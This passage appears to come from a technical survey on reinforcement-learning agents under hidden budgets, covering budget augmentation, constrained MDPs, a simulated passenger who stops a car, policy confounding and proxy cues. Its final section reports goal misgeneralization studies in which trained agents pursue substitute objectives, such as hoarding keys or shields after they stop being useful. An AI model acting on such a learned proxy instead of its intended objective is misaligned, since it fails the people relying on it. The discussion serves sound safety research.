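Sootla and colleagues also tested keeping the penalty but hiding the budget from the agent. On the double pendulum, the agent left much of the budget unspent and did much worse at the task. They describe this as hedging, much like the blind delivery robot's behavior. On the pendulum swing-up, hiding the budget did little harm. Every test there started from nearly the same position, so the agent had spent about the same amount by any given moment in every episode. They warn that this makes the benefit of seeing the budget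 easy to overlook.

An agent that sees its remaining budget can also cope with limits it hasn't met before. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those amounts, except that they broke the limit in some episodes. Drawing the training budget at random between 5 and 100 improved compliance. But budget augmentation reveals only the budget, and the rest of the environment can stay partly hidden, as in Lamb and colleagues' setup for language models.

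There is some disagreement about whether average limits call for state augmentation too. A follow-up paper by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argues that they often do. Its example is a robot with two safe routes through a hazardous area. The routes cross, and switching routes there breaks the limit, so the robot's choice at the crossing has to depend on which route it arrived by. This need not contradict the result that policies without memory lose nothing under average limits. That result shows only that a good randomized policy exists, and a training algorithm may still fail to find it.

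### What the extra number costs

With a limit of Δ units of damage, the augmented problem has Δ + 1 copies of every original state. A task with 1,000 states and a limit of 50 units grows to 51,000 states, and a second budget of the same size increases the total to about 2.6 million.

Whole-number costs are the easy case. McMahan and Zhu measure the difficulty by the number of different running totals the agent could face, which they call cost diversity. If an agent can choose whether to add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to its total at successive steps, every combination gives a different total, so the number of totals doubles with each step. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, and McMahan and Zhu prove that this makes finding the best policy NP-hard. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that obeys them all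 is NP-hard.

Rounding avoids most of this. If the agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps, many totals become equal and it overspends by at most ε. Planning for a smaller budget prevents the overspend but can reduce the reward. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one took about two seconds for 100.

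A neural network can take the remaining budget as one more input, but Sootla and colleagues list scaling as a limitation because each further constraint adds another input and may require more training.

Recent theory has extended budget augmentation to harder settings. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that the state and remaining budget are still enough when the agent must guard against errors in its model of the environment. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same construction for agents that learn only from recorded data.

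Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study agents that run indefinitely without resets. They measure how much less reward the agent earns while learning than the best policy that meets the constraint, and how far the agent violates the constraint. For a broad class of tasks with finitely many states, their algorithm is the first efficient one whose bounds on both quantities grow only with √T after T steps. The best earlier efficient method had bounds that grew with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bounds after a million steps are 1,000 for the new algorithm and 10,000 for the earlier one. The drawback is again a larger state, because the tracked total can take up to about 4T^(3/2) values, or 23 million for a run of 32,000 steps.

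### When the costs are hidden too

Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows how much of its budget each action uses, so it can calculate what remains. The self-driving car in Tennenholtz and colleagues' model can't do this, because it doesn't know what annoys its passenger and observes only whether the ride continues.

In this model, the ride ends at step h with probability ρ(C_h − b). Here C_h is the sum of the hidden costs of everything the car has done so far, including its latest action, and ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At C_h = b the chance of a stop is one half. Tennenholtz and colleagues set b = 6 in their simulated tasks, which gives these hazards:

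| Accumulated cost | Chance of a stop at this step | Chance with one more unit of cost | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 50% | 23.1 |
| 9 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |

If every cost is zero, the hazard never changes and the model reduces to ordinary discounting. The discount factor is the probability of surviving each step:

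γ = 1 − ρ(−b) = 1 − 1/(1 + eᵇ) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) = ρ(b).

For b = 6, the discount factor ρ(b) is 0.9975, and the ride lasts about 404 steps on average. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the discount factor as ρ(−b), which would be 0.0025 and make the car ignore almost everything beyond the next step. This looks like a sign error, because their general formula, 1 − ρ(C − b), gives ρ(b) when C is zero.

If the car knew the costs, it could keep a running total, C. The chance of a stop depends on the past only through C, so a policy that sees the current state and C can do as well as one that remembers the whole ride. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) places this model in a larger family, in which an agent's past behavior changes the hidden conditions it works under. This model has only two such conditions, ride ongoing and ride ended.

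The car can learn the penalties because it observes at every step whether the passenger stops the ride. For any guess at the penalties, the formula gives the probability of what the car recorded at each step. The algorithm picks the penalties that make the whole record most likely, with a slight preference for smaller values. The car learns from uninterrupted rides as well as interrupted ones. If it changes lanes ten times and the passenger does nothing, the penalty for a lane change is probably small.

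Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in each estimated cost is at most on the order of

√(κSAHL³ / n),

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here n is the number of times the car has taken that action in that state at that step of the ride. S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and L limits the size of the costs. The bound shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many visits. Because it applies to each action separately, the algorithm can use it to plan. An overall bound on the error would also be possible, but planning with it is computationally intractable.

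The factor κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the totals a ride can reach. In the middle of the curve the slope is ¼, so κ would be 4 if the total always stayed there. At zero cost with b = 6, the slope is about 0.0025 and κ is at least 405, so the same bound requires about a hundred times as many visits. More visits are needed because one more lane change barely affects the chance of a stop when the passenger is perfectly calm or about to stop the car anyway, as the last column of the table shows. κ reflects the worst case over all possible rides, and Tennenholtz and colleagues leave open whether a car needs accurate costs everywhere to drive well.

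The car has to try unfamiliar actions until its cost estimates are good. The algorithm subtracts a margin from each estimated cost, and the margin shrinks with repeated visits. The car therefore treats unfamiliar actions as having a lower cost than its best estimate, which leads it to try them.

### A driving game with an impatient passenger

The practical version of the algorithm, TermPG, trains three neural networks to predict the penalty for each action from records of where rides ended. It takes the lowest of the three predictions at each step, adds up these values over a recent window and gives the total to the driving policy as an extra input. This is budget augmentation with an estimated running total. TermPG also replaces the fixed discount factor with the estimated chance that the ride continues after each step, so future rewards count for less as the passenger gets more annoyed.

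Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on a driving game they built, in which the car earns reward for overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, every coin the car collects adds one unit of hidden penalty. In another, five people watched recorded driving and marked 512 points where they would have stopped the car, and a model trained on those marks simulated the passenger. The researchers also added hidden penalties to four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. In Breakout, for instance, the agent incurred a penalty for leaving its paddle at the edge of the screen.

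They compared TermPG with a standard algorithm that ignores stops, one with a memory of the ride, and one that pays a fixed penalty for each stop. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, without the penalties:

| Task | Ignores stops | Memory | Fixed penalty | TermPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Driving, human data | 4.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
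| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

TermPG has the highest average on every task, but some of the margins are small compared with the variation between runs. On the human data, for example, TermPG scored 8.3 ± 1.3 and the fixed penalty scored 7.4 ± 1.7. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that TermPG doubled the reward of the best baseline on the coin task, but the gain in their reported averages is about 47%. Adding a penalty for TermPG's own estimated costs raised its human-data score to 11.8 and lowered its Breakout score to 2.3.

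The agent with a memory could in principle have matched TermPG, since the history of a ride determines its accumulated cost. But it did worse on every task than the agent that ignored stops, except on the human data, where the two were level. Having the information in its history evidently wasn't enough for the agent to learn to use it from occasional stops. A fixed penalty marks a stop as bad but doesn't identify which earlier actions led to it.

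Including the estimated total as an input doesn't explain all of TermPG's advantage either. When the researchers kept that input but fixed the discount factor at 0.99, the value the baselines used, the Breakout score fell from 8.2 to 0.5 and the human-data score from 8.3 to 5.9. TermPG's own discount factor starts near 0.9975 when costs are low, so some of its gain may come from giving later rewards more weight rather than from modeling the passenger. The experiments don't include a baseline with a higher discount factor, which would separate the two effects.

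TermPG worked well even when it assumed the wrong length for the passenger's memory. The simulated passengers remembered only the car's last 30 decisions, or the last 35 for the human data. Setting the algorithm's window to half or twice the true length made little difference on most tasks. The assumption that annoyances simply add up is harder to check, and Tennenholtz and colleagues name it as the main limitation of their model. The model also does not show whether the car has learned what its passenger likes or only how to avoid being stopped.

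## How agents substitute visible cues for hidden variables

Pardo and colleagues noted that an agent without a clock may still see something that changes with time, such as the distance it has travelled. A robot that always walks at one metre per second can tell that 40 seconds have passed when it has travelled 40 metres. Distance is a proxy estimate, a visible cue that the agent uses to infer a hidden variable because the two were correlated in training.

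Ordinary training is enough to make an agent substitute a visible cue for a hidden variable. The algorithm strengthens any link between observations and actions that earns more reward, whether the observation causes the reward or only accompanies it. As long as distance corresponds to time, a policy that relies on distance earns as much reward as one that keeps track of time.

A visible cue can also reduce how much an agent needs to remember. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) proved in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* that if an observation reveals a past event with certainty, the agent can drop at least one item from its history and predict its next observation equally well. They then trained agents to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path leading to it. A simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action received more reward with the path than one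 with 64 did without it. Agents also benefited from a fading trail they left themselves, although the reward included no incentive to use it.

The theorem requires certainty, and a cue can seem certain only because the agent always behaves in the same way.

### Cues that depend on the agent's own habits

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this problem policy confounding. A cue correlates with a hidden variable only because the agent follows its usual policy. Their main example is a maze with two goals at the far end. A green or purple signal in the starting cell shows which goal is correct. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for each step. It always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input also includes its recent observations, so it can remember the signal.

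If the agent moves at random, it needs both the signal and its location to predict the reward. A well-trained agent takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From then on, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal and still reach the correct goal every time.

Suau and colleagues formalize this using state representations. A representation Φ keeps some of the variables the agent has observed and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict rewards and transitions in every state, and π-Markov if they are enough in the states the policy π visits. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation contains the signal and the current location. Under the best policy, location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

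The test for policy confounding is an intervention. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in the predicted transitions. The left side is the reward when the agent gets into the situation by following its policy. On the right, "do" means that someone puts the agent there, and everything Φ leaves out can take any possible value. An agent that reaches the green goal by following the best policy always earns 1 point, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places it at the green goal, it may gain or lose a point, depending on the signal.

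Suau and colleagues prove that any π-Markov representation is confounded if it uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. If such a representation passed the intervention test, it would predict correctly in every state, including those the policy never visits. It would then be a Markov representation with fewer variables than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

This explains why a good policy can make a necessary variable look redundant. A poor policy visits many combinations of signal and location, and the agent needs the signal to tell them apart. As the policy improves, it stops visiting most of these combinations. But the theorem doesn't show that training will make the agent discard the signal, so the researchers tested this directly.

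### The frozen maze and the missing key

PPO agents trained in the ordinary maze were regularly tested in the Frozen T-Maze, where ice in the middle pushes agents from the upper route to the lower one, and vice versa. The resulting paths are also possible in the ordinary maze, so an agent that still used the signal could find the correct goal. Test scores rose at first, then fell as the agents settled into their two usual routes.

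The researchers also changed the color of the signal in the agents' stored observations and measured how much this changed the agents' choice of action. Before training, the change had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the upper right of the maze, close to the goals. By 100,000 steps, this effect had disappeared, while the signal's effect in the starting cell had grown. The agents had therefore learned to use the remembered signal near the goals, then stopped using it there.

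Key2Door is closer to a hidden budget, because the hidden variable is something the agent carries. The agent has to pick up a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. It sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has picked up the key. In training it always starts near the key and has picked it up by the time it nears the door, so it learns to treat being near the door as evidence that it has the key. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key, and PPO agents again did worse on this test as training went on.

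In a third task, Diversion, nothing is hidden, and the agent sees both its row and column in a small grid. Its usual route never leaves the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in and fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

The researchers compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, with DQN, which also learns from stored experience. The table shows what happened to test performance after the agents had settled on a policy:

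| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| PPO with 20% random actions | Stays high | No improvement | Improves |
| DQN, last 100,000 experiences | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
| DQN, last 10,000 experiences | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| DQN, last 10,000 experiences, 10% exploration | Stays high | No improvement | Improves |

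The size of the replay buffer matters because DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a buffer of 10,000 experiences contains nothing from the exploration phase. A buffer of 100,000 still holds those early experiences, in which the agent reached the same places by different routes. The larger buffer would lose them too if training continued long enough.

Random actions did not help in Key2Door, and a later version of the task, in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggests why. In this version, the agent can move only left or right. The table below shows how often it has the key when it reaches location 6, next to the door.

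| Chance of choosing the best action | Has the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 60% | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In Key2Door, even an agent that moves entirely at random usually has the key by the time it reaches the door. If random moves replace 20% of a perfect agent's actions, half of those moves happen to be correct, which puts the agent in the bottom row of the table. A random move can't make the agent lose the key, although in the maze it can put the agent on the other route.

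### Advantages as a partial remedy

Many training algorithms, including PPO, raise or lower the probability of an action according to a score. One possible score is Q, the expected return after taking that action. At location 6, moving right has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update with a score of zero changes nothing, so many updates raise the probability of moving right and none directly lower it.

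The usual alternative is the advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the value estimate for the situation as the agent represents it. If the agent represents only its location, V averages over the cases with and without the key. Suau proves that

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Here P is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average Q of the others. In the first row of the table, the agent has the key and moves right on 41.6% of its steps at location 6. Q̃ is about 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523 = 0.305.

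The advantage therefore gives common cases a small push and rare ones a large one. With a 90% chance of choosing the best action, moving right with the key gets a push of only 0.006, while moving right without it gets −0.994. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and altered versions of all three tasks, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones.

PPO normally uses advantages already, yet it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau attributes this to most implementations rescaling the advantages in each training batch, which removes the difference in size between common and rare cases. In Key2Door, agents failed the test when trained with this rescaling and passed when trained without it. The earlier difference between PPO and DQN may therefore be partly due to the rescaling.

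Training on advantages is probably only a partial remedy. A strong push against moving right without the key helps only if this case appears in the training data, and it is extremely rare when the agent has a 90% chance of choosing the best action. Larger batches are more likely to include rare cases, and they helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the maze. The agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of routes through the maze, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied experience. Suau tested only small grid worlds and doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a correct representation.

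The later Key2Door also differs from the original by showing the agent whether it has the key, but agents trained on Q-values learned to ignore this information. A robot might ignore its battery gauge in the same way if its position predicted its charge equally well throughout training.

### Timers and postures

Larger tasks provide some evidence of the same problem. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents rewarded for moving right in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. Maps of what influenced the agents' actions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, and background objects such as clouds. All of these change as the character moves through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training score of 5,000.

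Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it shows that the scoreboard was hurting performance on new levels.

Suau and colleagues illustrate this result with an agent that crosses a grid and sees both its location and the time. Once the agent always takes the same route, it can infer its location from the time alone and ignore the location it sees. Showing an agent the time can therefore give it a new proxy for location, which fails as soon as something delays the agent.

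The evidence on posture is less direct. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained simulated robots to walk and then made each agent take over partway through another agent's run. On a humanoid robot, agents trained with the PPO algorithm failed 3.9% of the time on their own runs and 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents. For agents trained with SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. On a four-legged robot, takeovers failed only about 2% to 10% of the time.

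Each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in its own fixed posture, so after a takeover it had to correct the posture it inherited without falling. Suau and colleagues interpret this as policy confounding, because an agent with a fixed routine can use posture to tell what to do next. But the takeover experiment doesn't test whether agents use posture to judge their progress. They may never have learned to recover from unfamiliar positions. In either case, broadening the agent's experience by restarting SAC training from states it had visited earlier cut takeover failures by more than two thirds in most settings.

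### Using movement as a clock

An agent can also create its own cue. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. While the agent looks at a cross on a screen, a red flash starts the interval and a yellow flash ends it. The agent must then wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. The intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds.

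An agent with an LSTM, a type of neural network with internal memory, was almost perfectly accurate. Its internal activity rose steadily during the interval and fell back at the same rate while the agent waited, much like a counter. The agent also handled intervals it had not seen in training.

An agent without internal memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the red flash, it moved its gaze along nearly the same path every time. The longer the interval, the further along this path it was when the yellow flash appeared. It then switched to another path, which brought it to the target at about the right time. The agent therefore used its gaze position to track how much time had passed.

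This clock had clear weaknesses. The agent's waiting times varied more than the LSTM agent's. It waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, and it did worse on intervals it had not trained on. The method also depends on the agent following its usual path. If something moved the agent's gaze partway through, the agent would presumably misjudge the time, although the researchers didn't test this.

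Agents without memory don't always find a visible cue that lets them track time. In *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), an agent cooks soup in an oven that runs for either a short or a long time, and has to deliver the soup to the counter that matches the cooking time. Only 8.3% of runs without memory succeeded, compared with 98% to 100% for the larger LSTM agents. The kitchen may have too few distinct positions for an agent to track time by where it stands.

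The same benchmark has a task in which the soup is always ready after a fixed time. The agent without memory did well by trying the oven over and over, since checking early carried no penalty. A good score on a task with a hidden deadline is therefore not enough to show that an agent is estimating the time.

Agents with memory can keep time without any visible cue. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found units in such agents that become active at particular moments, and others whose activity steadily rises or falls with time. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an LSTM agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. Its internal activity settled into a four-frame cycle. When shown blank frames instead of the video, the agent still earned the maximum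 of 5 points per episode, and with random frames it earned 4.35.

However, agents trained only on blank, unchanging or random frames never learned the task. The successful agent apparently needed coherent video to develop its clock, but not to keep time afterwards. Testing an agent with the cue removed can therefore show whether it still depends on that cue.

### What would stand in for a hidden budget

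An accurate internal clock doesn't measure how much of a budget an agent has spent. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) studies robots with memory that learn repetitive tasks from demonstrations. The demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time on one task and 80% on another. This is about twice as accurate as always guessing the most common number. After a period in which nothing happens, the robots overestimate how much they have done. The demonstrations contain almost no such pauses, so training never penalizes this mistake. (Imitation learners can come to copy their own last action for a similar reason.)

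A robot vacuum cleaner without a battery gauge could make the same kind of mistake. Several cues might tell it how much charge it has used:

| Cue | Why it matches spending in training | What breaks the match | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since leaving the dock | The robot works at a steady pace | A closed door makes it wait, using little power | Returns too early |
| Position in the house | It always cleans the rooms in the same order | Someone carries it to the last room with a full battery | Returns too early |
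| Patches cleaned | Every patch uses the same amount of power | The owner buys a thick carpet | Runs out of power |
| Fading daylight | It always starts at the same hour | It starts later in the day | Returns too early |

Suppose a cleaning robot's battery holds 100 units of energy, each patch of bare floor uses 1 unit, and the trip back to the dock uses 10. In training, the robot learns to turn back after 90 patches. The owner then lays a carpet that doubles the energy needed to clean the first 40 patches. The robot should now turn back after 50 patches, when it has used 90 units. If it goes by the number of patches, it keeps cleaning and runs out of power after 60.

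All four cues track the running total, not the limit. If the battery ages and holds only 80 units, each cue can still accurately indicate how much charge the robot has used, but the robot will turn back too late. Language models that misjudge how much room is left in their context window could be wrong about either how much they have used or how large the window is.

The best way to break a misleading correlation depends on its source. Position correlates with spending because of the robot's own routine. This is policy confounding, and more varied routes could weaken the link. Daylight correlates with spending because of the household's schedule, so the designer would have to vary the starting hour rather than the routes.

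A few random moves may not be enough to break even the link between the robot's position and its battery charge. Key2Door suggests that this is because random moves don't recharge the battery, so a robot far from the dock will still usually have used a lot of power. Starting some training runs in distant rooms with a full battery would break the link more directly. The robot would also need another way to work out its remaining charge, such as a gauge or a memory of what it has done.

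The same change is a useful test. As with the robot that docked at dusk, the designer can then supply the missing information, in this case by adding a gauge. If the robot still heads home too early, the cause may be goal misgeneralization, or the robot may have learned to ignore the gauge.

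## When a substitute becomes the objective

If a cleaning robot still returns to its dock early after the designer adds a battery gauge, it may have an exact reading of its charge and still prefer to save it. In training, saving charge always went together with getting back to the dock, so the robot could have come to value saving charge for its own sake. An agent trained under tight deadlines could come to value finishing quickly in the same way.

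A robot may save energy because it has a wrong estimate of its charge or because saving energy has become its proxy objective. Nobody can tell which by watching it work under the limit it trained with.

### A price learned under one budget

Under an average budget B, the agent should maximize its policy's expected reward J(π) while keeping expected spending J_C(π) within B. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to rewrite this problem:

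max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − B).

Here λ is the adjustable penalty per unit of spending. For any fixed λ, the term λB is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy maximizes J(π) − λJ_C(π), which is reward minus λ times spending. The budget affects the policy only through λ. Because λ rises when the agent overspends and falls when it has budget to spare, it settles at a level that suits the training budget.

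An agent can end up acting on such a price even if no price appears in its training. Suppose six jobs worth 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points arrive in random order in every episode. The agent must accept or refuse each job on arrival, and each accepted job uses one unit of budget. The budget in training is always 3, and the episode ends when it is used up. The agent sees what each job is worth but not the budget. Its best policy is to accept the jobs worth 6, 5 and 4 and refuse the rest, for 15 points. It would behave the same way if it accepted only jobs worth more than a price of 3.5, or any other price between 3 and 4.

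The table shows what happens if the agent keeps this threshold when the budget changes.

| Budget | Right price | Best total | Average total at a price of 3.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

With a budget of 5, the agent refuses the jobs worth 3 and 2, losing 5 points. With a budget of 1, it takes whichever of the three best jobs arrives first. It averages 5 points, although it could have earned 6 by waiting for the best job.

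A fixed price fits the training budget exactly only because every episode has the same six jobs. If the jobs' values varied between episodes, an agent with a threshold of 3.5 would sometimes run out of budget early and sometimes leave part of it unspent. The alternative is budget augmentation, which adds the budget to the agent's inputs. The price method adds no such input, so the agent can't adjust its behavior to a new budget. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, includes agents trained by each method.

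We can't tell from the threshold alone why the agent refuses the job worth 3 points. An agent that wants as many points as possible and believes its budget is 3 units would refuse it. So would an agent that knows it has budget to spare but counts every unit spent as a loss of 3.5 points.

### Why training might produce the wrong objective

The argument that an agent may learn the wrong objective has four premises:

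1. In training, the hidden limit goes together with something else, such as a fixed price or a visible cue.
2. A policy that pursues this substitute earns as much reward as one that pursues the intended objective.
3. Nothing in training favors the intended objective over the substitute.
4. In deployment, the limit and the substitute come apart.

If all four hold, the agent may keep competently pursuing the substitute after it has stopped being useful. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in those situations, and the two objectives diverge badly in other situations, then the method may produce an agent that pursues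 the wrong objective in those other situations.

The six jobs meet this definition of ambiguity. With a budget of 3, "earn the most points within the budget" and "earn the most points, minus 3.5 per unit spent" both require the agent to accept the jobs worth 6, 5 and 4. But the theorem shows only that the wrong objective is possible. How likely it is depends on how well the premises describe real training.

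Real correlations usually have exceptions, and a few might be enough to teach the agent the difference between the substitute and the objective. The problem of agents pursuing a substitute became widely known through experiments from 2021 and 2022, most of which used small networks in simple games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this type of experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization.

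Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. A maze task, in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese, required more variation. The agent kept heading for the upper right corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area around that corner.

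Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why rare exceptions can fail to rule out a substitute objective. Training never finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at any policy whose return is within some tolerance of it. A policy that pursues the substitute can fall within that tolerance if the situations that separate the two objectives are rare enough. Suppose the six-job agent sees its budget on a display, and the budget is 5 in 1% of training episodes and 3 in the rest. If the agent ignores the display, it loses 5 points in each of those rare episodes, or 0.05 points per episode on average, out of about 15.

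They propose training against an adversary that picks the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. For the six-job agent, the adversary would pick a budget of 6. They prove that this method prevents goal misgeneralization if training comes close to its ideal. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The method also can't compensate for a budget the agent never sees. If the six-job agent uses a fixed threshold and the hidden budget can be anywhere from 1 to 6, its lowest possible worst-case loss is 3 points, which it achieves by accepting the best four or five jobs.

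Two objectives can have the same best policy and still require different actions after a mistake. Suppose the six-job agent has a budget of 3 and accepts the job worth 2 first. It should now hold out for the jobs worth 6 and 5, which add 11 points. An agent with a fixed threshold of 3.5 instead takes whichever two of the three best jobs come first, and adds 10 points on average. Early training therefore contains evidence against the fixed threshold, but the agent can benefit from it only if it remembers what it has accepted. These mistakes become rarer as the policy improves, much as in policy confounding.

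Training data that shows the right objective also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward arrives when the lamp lights up, so its timing shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light both press it as often as they can, so training that selects agents by their behavior doesn't favor either one.

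Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game with episodes of different lengths. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing but destroy monsters on contact. The agent sees the whole grid and its stock of shields, but not a clock. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was a good policy. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

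The short-episode agent had received points for apples and never for shields, so its training data contained the information it needed to tell which one was rewarded. It could also see when the monsters were gone, so a wrong guess about something hidden doesn't easily explain its behavior.

Training algorithms learn some objectives more easily than others, even when those objectives earn the same reward. In principle, this could favor the intended objective. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color rather than shape.

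Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of the earlier result. The first goal also persisted after training on the second. If thrift works the same way, an agent trained first on a tight budget and then on a generous one might stay too thrifty, but Brown and Young didn't test budgets.

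Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect a bias towards substitutes. An agent that pursues the real objective has to work out what serves it in each situation, whereas training can build in a useful substitute from the start. A child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts needs much less reasoning than one who has to calculate how the injury would affect its chances of having descendants. Substitutes can also be simpler to represent. A fixed price is a single number, while the right price under a hidden budget requires an estimate of the budget. The third premise is therefore too weak, because training may favor the substitute when limits are hidden.

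**Changes in deployment.** A substitute can do harm only when the limit changes, as when something scarce in training becomes plentiful in deployment, or the reverse. The six-job agent loses nothing if its budget stays at 3, whatever it values.

Langosco and colleagues tested this with keys and chests in a maze. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open another chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. In terms of the six-job example, it had learned a value for keys that was right only while they were scarce.

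The game displayed the agent's collected keys in the corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures of keys instead of opening the remaining chests. A display of resources can therefore become a target.

None of this shows how often agents learn a wrong objective in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

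### Habits or objectives

The argument also assumes that a trained agent has an objective. Turner (2022) gives a reason to doubt this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as "if there is trash in front of me, pick it up", and isn't something the agent aims for. The six-job agent might likewise have a habit of refusing jobs worth 3 or less, without any belief about its budget or any preference for thrift.

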